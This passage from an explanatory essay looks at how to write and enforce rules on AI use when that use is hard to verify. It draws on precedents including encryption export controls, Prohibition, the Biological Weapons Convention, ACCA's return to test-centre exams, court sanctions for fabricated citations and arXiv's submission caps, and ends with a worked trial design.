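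The evidence that the ban drove AI use into hiding is inconsistent. In the first row, admitted use fell by four-fifths while estimated use fell by only 13%. But when the researchers disabled copy and paste, workers who had received the request were more likely to admit using AI than those who hadn't. Each group had only about 80 people, so a few different answers could change these percentages considerably.

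There is better evidence that workers concealed their use in general. The researchers identified 31 people who had almost certainly used AI, because they finished implausibly fast or pasted text from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it. Workers who knew about studies tracking AI use were also no less likely to use it, which gives little support to the idea that knowing about monitoring deters people.

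The request also had a drawback. Among summaries the classifier judged human, those by workers who had received the direct request contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. That loss could be acceptable to researchers studying how people summarise, but less so to a company that only wants a good summary.

Obstacles to AI use can also remove evidence of it. Copying and pasting was a useful sign of AI use, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out, so disabling it made people who still used AI harder to identify.

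The workers were strangers doing a short task in 2023, so the exact percentages don't transfer to students, who have more to lose from a penalty and often more to gain from a good mark. The experiment also measured behaviour within minutes of the request. Outside the experiment, AI-written reviews fell only briefly after the cancer journals' ban, and 506 ICML reviewers broke a ban they had agreed to follow. A classroom trial would need to last at least a semester to find out whether compliance fades. It should also test students without AI at the end, because most classroom bans are meant to protect learning.

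### Encryption exports

Export controls on encryption are an older example. In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to export it. Officials could easily check the products that large companies sold, but they could not control what people copied over the internet. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then closed the case without charges. His supporters later exported the program's source code as printed books, which the controls did not cover, and people overseas scanned the pages to recreate the software.

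In January 2000, the government eased its ban, allowing companies to export most encryption products after a technical review but keeping restrictions on certain countries and some government buyers. It did so partly because the ban had failed to contain the software, and partly because American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors and lobbied for the change. Online commerce also needed strong encryption, and some courts had begun to treat source code as protected speech.

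The old controls had still affected behaviour. For years, American companies sold foreign customers deliberately weakened versions of their products. This supports the case for repeal, because the controls mostly burdened law-abiding companies and their customers, while anyone determined to obtain strong encryption could download it. A ban on using Chinese open-weight models could likewise burden people who comply while others download the models anyway.

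### Alcohol prohibition

National Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933) banned making, selling and transporting alcohol but not drinking it. The authorities could easily find a large brewery or an open saloon, but home stills, smuggled bottles and false medical prescriptions were much harder to detect.

Many people obeyed anyway, or at least drank less because alcohol became expensive and hard to get. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, illness and arrests to estimate that consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70%. These estimates are indirect, since nobody recorded illegal sales. If they are roughly right, the ban reduced drinking by about a third even though many people violated it.

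Becker's model suggests harsher penalties when detection is weak, and Congress tried this during national prohibition. In 1929, it raised the maximum prison sentence for a first offence from six months to five years. Four years later, the states ratified an amendment that ended the ban. Organised crime and corruption had damaged prohibition's reputation, and during the Depression the government wanted the tax revenue and jobs that a legal alcohol industry would bring.

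Poor enforcement was only part of the reason for Prohibition's repeal, and some states kept their own bans. Most states regulated alcohol through licences and taxes. According to Miron and Zwiebel, drinking did not jump immediately after repeal but returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level over the next decade. Habits formed under the ban may have delayed the increase, but so may the Depression, which left people with less money for alcohol.

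Prohibition reduced drinking even though many people violated it, which suggests that a widely violated ban can still have an effect. But reduced use is not enough to justify a ban. Many people valued moderate drinking, so part of the fall in consumption was a loss, and the illegal trade caused harms that legal sellers did not.

### A weapons ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention offers the best support for keeping a ban that nobody can check. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It was the first disarmament treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. But it set up no inspection system, and a laboratory that develops vaccines can look much like one that develops weapons.

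The Soviet Union helped bring the treaty into force and secretly kept a large weapons programme. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak struck the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States made the outbreak one of the main charges in its case that the Soviets were breaking the ban, according to documents at the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1989, a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and gave an insider's account of the programme. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

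Evidence did surface, but only after many years and partly through luck. The lack of evidence before then also did harm. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its own programme, which gave impetus to the Soviet one. Because the treaty had no inspections, even a state willing to give up its weapons had reason to fear that its rival had kept them.

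The treaty's defenders point to the standard it set. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, credits it with helping to deter countries from acquiring biological weapons for over 30 years. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but acknowledged that it still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

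It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because the United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and many armed forces considered such weapons unreliable. But the ban is worth keeping because states that obey it lose little. They give up a weapon of doubtful military value and can still do medical research, so repeal would help them less than lifting an AI ban would help an honest student who wants to use AI. Repealing the treaty would also remove the legal basis for condemning a weapons programme discovered later.

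The case for an unverifiable ban is strongest when the forbidden conduct has little legitimate value and could do great harm, as with using AI to design biological weapons. The case is weaker for a ban on using AI to correct an author's grammar. A ban on having a chatbot write a student's essay falls between these, because writing the essay may be useful practice in one course and a minor chore in another.

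### When states can verify a ban

States rarely agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement could allow them to inspect each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own side attack.

In a simplified version of their model, let τ be the chance that monitoring reveals a secret attempt to arm. Deterring cheating requires τ to be at least some minimum, τ₁. Beyond some maximum, τ₂, the inspected state has revealed so much that its rival would prefer to exploit the information instead of keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if

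τ₁ ≤ τ₂

A stronger temptation to cheat raises the minimum, and valuable secrets near the inspected site lower the maximum. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was.

In negotiations between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections, because spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build. They failed to limit air and land forces. Factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and checking would have required inspectors inside each country. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have exposed its shortage of military supplies, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

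Iraq had a similar problem in the 1990s. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service to establish that he had ended his weapons programmes. But the United States was also trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and information from the inspections could have been useful to them. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had stopped the programmes. Most of Iraq's earlier biological programme had come to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

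Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off by limiting what inspectors learn. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time. It proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The weight fingerprints proposed for AI training serve the same purpose.

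But better technology doesn't automatically make agreements easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as verification. In the paper's model, these tools may raise the chance of catching a cheat but also reduce how much monitoring a state can safely accept.

Later research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, identifies two features that affect the trade-off. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, because inspectors need closer access when the two look alike. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology can learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

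| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: satellites could verify limits | Warships: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: states accepted close inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: states reached almost no agreements |

Modern biotechnology belongs in the bottom right. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception there, because states agreed to the ban even though they could not verify it. Military AI will probably belong there too. The same model might plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and inspecting it closely enough to tell which could expose secrets about both. A limit on large training runs avoids some of this difficulty, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the finished model is for.

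AI may also give states less reason to accept restraint. An article about AI in War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. A state that expects the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting monopoly might not accept equality, even if it could verify every limit.

If inspecting a technology reveals too much, states can instead forbid particular acts whose effects others can see, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Enforcing such a rule requires less access to laboratories and data centres. But states can respond only after the damage is done, so the rule is a poor substitute for a ban on weapons such as engineered viruses.

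## How can rules be written when AI use is hard to verify?

A rule about AI is easier to enforce if nobody has to find out how someone did their work. A judge can punish a lawyer for citing a case that doesn't exist without knowing whether AI invented it, just as states can condemn a cyberattack on a hospital without inspecting the attacker's computers. The table compares this kind of rule with four others.

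| Design | What someone has to verify | Who checks | What an error costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the check to a controlled place | Who is in the room and what they brought | Exam staff | A cheat qualifies, or an honest candidate loses a sitting | Long projects, and people who live far away |
| Ask for records of the work | Whether the records are genuine and fit the result | Editors or examiners | An honest person without drafts looks guilty | Faked records |
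| Punish the harmful result | Whether the work contains the harm, such as an invented source | Judges, opponents, readers | Little, if the accused can produce the source | Harm that the finished work doesn't show |
| Limit volume | How much each person has submitted | Software | A good paper has to wait | People who share out their submissions |
| Put the duty on suppliers | Whether a product works as the law requires | A regulator | A company has to fix or defend its product | Tools from outside the regulator's reach |

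### Moving the check

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, let people sit its exams at home during the Covid-19 pandemic while an invigilator watched remotely. From March 2026 it moved most of these exams back to test centres. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attribute the decision to security concerns "as technology evolves". Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. One student told the newspaper that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

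ACCA kept its ban on outside help but stopped letting people sit exams at home, because it could no longer enforce the ban there.

ACCA still offers remote exams in countries where it has no test centre, and its sustainability diploma is still examined remotely everywhere. These exceptions leave some of the old problem in place. To stop other students from using the first exception, ACCA cancels the result of anyone who sits an exam in a different country from the one they booked. Checking a candidate's country is much easier than checking for a second phone behind the laptop.

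Honest students bear much of the burden of limits on remote exams. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* relayed complaints that Northern Ireland had only one exam centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. ACCA offers disabled students adjustments at its centres, but these don't shorten the journey.

Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that another British body, the Association of Taxation Technicians, kept its online exams and explicitly banned AI in its rules, backed by webcams and the threat of disqualification. Keeping exams online is cheaper for candidates but relies on the kind of monitoring that ACCA had stopped trusting. Pass rates alone won't show which body was right, because a fall at ACCA could mean that fewer people cheated or that candidates did worse after a long journey.

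### Asking for records

If people have to do the work at home, a rule-maker can ask them to show how they did it, as NeurIPS did with authors whose papers had high detector scores. Of the 55 policy documents Ansari examined, 21 mentioned oral checks or evidence of the writing process.

A version history shows an examiner whether an essay grew over a week or was pasted in all at once. But an honest author may paste from another file, and software can type out a finished text slowly, with pauses and corrections. Records are more reliable if the institution keeps them itself. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest that conferences send reviewers to approved AI tools that protect confidentiality. The logs would show what a reviewer asked for, though not whether the reviewer also used another chatbot.

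Such records can also expose more than AI use. A version history may show when an author works, which ideas they abandoned and what colleagues wrote in the margins. A chatbot log can be more intrusive, because people often use the same account to ask about private matters. An institution can reduce the intrusion by asking for the least revealing record that would answer its question and deleting it after a fixed period.

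Fewer honest authors will also fail a records check if the institution asks only those it has some reason to suspect. Suppose 5% of 1,000 honest authors have no usable drafts, perhaps because they wrote by hand or lost a file. If a journal demands records from everyone, 50 of them fail. If it asks only those whom a detector flags, and the detector wrongly flags 2%, about 20 have to hand over their records and about one of them has none. That author needs another way to answer, such as a conversation about the paper. Announcing the requirement before people start work would further reduce the number of honest authors who fail.

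### Punishing the result

Courts have the longest experience with rules that punish AI errors. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited seven nonexistent cases. In response, some judges issued orders for their own courtrooms. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they had not drafted a filing with generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text.

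That November, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate. Anyone who used AI would have had to confirm that a human had reviewed "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis", according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule.

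The proposal allowed AI and never took effect, so this was not a retreat from a ban either. The court also didn't say that it couldn't detect violations. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recalled that many of the 13 comments the court received argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and that the court had agreed. A commentary in the Texas Lawbook had warned that the certificate would lead to side disputes over the certificate. Other critics found the rule ambiguous and feared that it would discourage useful applications of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). The court reminded lawyers that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

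*Fletcher* shows how the existing rules work. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a single reply brief. The lawyer first blamed public legal databases and admitted using AI only when the court asked directly. The court fined her $2,500. The judges only had to open the cited cases to establish that the quotations were false. They worked much harder to find out where the quotations came from, including reading summaries of those cases on several legal websites. A rule about results makes that second inquiry unnecessary, although here the inquiry also exposed the lawyer's evasive answers.

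Sanctions have not stopped AI-invented content from appearing in court filings. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such content held an estimated 712 decisions worldwide by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 1,545 by 4 June 2026. These totals don't show how many more cases there would have been without sanctions. More lawyers now use AI, and judges have learned to look for its mistakes. But Elrod, whose court had thought in 2024 that the existing rules were a sufficient deterrent, wrote in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse.

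A $2,500 fine may be less than the value of the hours a lawyer saves by using AI on a brief. Damage to reputation can be a stronger deterrent. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Massachusetts judge's refusal to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case, partly because of an earlier sanction over eight invented cases. In a sample of 114 American cases, Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the internet, found that the lawyers caught overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms, where they have few colleagues to check their work.

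American courts still disagree about whether AI needs its own rule. In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighbouring states, required human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The Fifth Circuit had rejected a similar rule. Lawyers who don't check citations may ignore this requirement too, so it probably serves mainly as a reminder. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that a broader effort to write AI rules for the judiciary was close to being shelved, partly because of the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI.

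*Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) describes a state court rule that avoids defining AI use by requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A lawyer who invents a case without AI also breaks the rule. The Fifth Circuit has applied a similar standard to judges. In October 2026, it took a case away from a district judge whose orders had cited fabricated parties, fabricated quotations and a nonexistent case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

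arXiv, the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, also punishes visible errors. Authors may use AI if they disclose it, but since 2026 they have risked a year's suspension for submitting output they haven't checked. The site requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, CERN Courier (2026) reported. As at ICLR, an accused author can contest this kind of evidence.

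Careful cheats escape this design too, and mistakes are becoming harder to see. Elrod observed that AI now invents whole cases less often than it attributes false quotations to real ones, so a reader has to open the case to notice the error. The design also can't replace a ban whose purpose is to make people do the work themselves, because a chatbot's essay may contain no errors.

### Limiting volume

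In September 2026 arXiv, whose moderators are volunteers, received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

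Software can enforce the cap without judging whether AI wrote anything. But *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8% a month. One month is too little to show that the cap failed, because submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen faster without the cap. Still, the total can keep rising because the cap only limits how many papers each person submits. If everyone submitted two papers, about 21,000 people could account for all 42,152 submissions.

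The cap is also easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A better measure of the cap's success would be how long papers wait for a moderator, since the cap is meant to share out moderators' time.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is limiting how much science it publishes based on the number of volunteers, when AI allows researchers to produce real results faster. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. The objection is strongest for a productive researcher who has three good papers in one month and has to hold one back. Holding back a paper is a much smaller loss than being falsely accused, and it doesn't suggest misconduct.

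In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced its own cap of six applications a year for each lead researcher. It acted after one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. An application with several leaders counts against all of them, though a team could still avoid the cap by naming a different leader each time. The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, so its cap supports a ban instead of replacing it. The cap limits how many applications each researcher can lead, even if the NIH rarely proves that AI wrote one.

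Wrongly excluding a funding application does more harm than wrongly excluding a paper from arXiv. The paper can go online a month later, but a laboratory that misses a funding round may have to lay off staff.

### Putting the duty on suppliers

The EU requires AI companies to mark their output, so a regulator can test a few products instead of watching millions of users. The same approach could help courts. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study that the UNC Law Library cites. A regulator or a large customer could require such tools to link every quotation to its source passage. But a duty on suppliers covers only the tools they supply, and the eight invented cases that later counted against the Florida lawyer came from a law firm's own AI platform.

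### Writing a rule for changing technology

Better AI or better detectors may soon make any rule design unsuitable. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that the difficulty is the work of testing and installing tools, given their "short useful lifetime", rather than a lack of them. Rule-makers can prepare for this in three ways.

An institution that uses a detector should write a limit on false accusations into the rule. The limit can be looser where a flag only prompts a second reading, and it has to count accusations against people who used AI in ways the rules allow.

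The institution then needs enough test material to know whether the detector meets the cap. If the true false positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. For this to be below 5%, n has to be about

n ≈ 3 / r

To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one text in 1,000, testers need to run it on about 3,000 texts by people who followed the rules and get no flags.

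The rule should require the detector to be retested on a schedule, such as every six months, and sooner when a major new model appears. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend keeping a recipe for making test texts instead of a fixed collection. An institution could take old human drafts, have a chatbot polish some and rewrite others, and repeat this with each new model. If a retest is overdue, staff should not be allowed to use the detector's results as evidence. Otherwise the easiest course will be to keep using an outdated tool.

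**Conditions for change.** Ansari recorded a "volatility note", a warning that rules may change, for 32 of the 55 policy documents. Such a warning does not tell anyone what would change the rules. ACCA, for example, has said only that most remote exams will not return "for the foreseeable future". It could instead pay people to try to cheat in trial remote exams, and bring remote exams back if invigilators caught, say, 95 out of 100 cheats.

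A rule needs more than a review date. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. This guarantees a discussion, but the evidence may not be ready for it. The thresholds for tightening and loosening a rule should be far enough apart that small changes in a test result don't reverse the rule every year. Any stricter rule should apply only to work started after it is announced.

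### A worked example

Suppose a professional body has 4,000 trainees a year, and each writes a report at home advising an imaginary client. Some examiners want to ban AI from the report, while others want to allow it if trainees disclose it.

Ansari proposes deciding what evidence an assessment must provide before deciding what role AI may have in it. The body wants to know that new members can advise a client unaided, but it also believes that trainees learn from writing the report, and these two purposes need different rules.

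The body first considers a ban backed by a detector. The body will accept at most two wrongful findings a year, which is 0.05% of its 4,000 trainees. Showing that the detector meets this limit would take about 6,000 reports known to be written without AI, but the body has only 900, all from before ChatGPT. Even if the detector flagged none of those, it could still wrongly flag up to 0.33% of trainees, or 13 a year, so the body cannot treat a flag as proof.

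The body can instead have two examiners interview each trainee in person for 15 minutes about a new client, and let nobody qualify without passing. For 4,000 trainees, this takes 2,000 hours of examiners' time, which at £60 an hour costs £120,000, or £30 per trainee. If the body can't afford that, it could interview a random 400 trainees for a tenth of the price. It would then know how well trainees do on average, but the other 3,600 would qualify without an interview.

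The interview tests whether trainees can work without AI, whatever the rule for the report. The body can also find out, without catching anyone, whether banning AI in the report makes them learn more. For one year, it bans AI for a random half of the trainees and permits it with disclosure for the rest. The report earns no marks, so neither group gains an unfair advantage. The body then compares the interview failure rates of the two groups, including trainees who ignored the ban, to measure the effect of having the ban, however many trainees obey it.

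If about 10% of trainees fail, groups of 2,000 would measure the difference to within roughly two percentage points. Before the trial starts, the body writes down what it will do:

- If the failure rate is at least three points lower under the ban, it will ban AI from all reports, even though it expects to catch few violators.
- If the ban lowers the failure rate by less than one point, or raises it, it will permit AI with disclosure.
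- If the result falls in between, it will repeat the trial with the next year's trainees.
- It will run a new trial after three years in any case, because both the tools and the work of its members will have changed.
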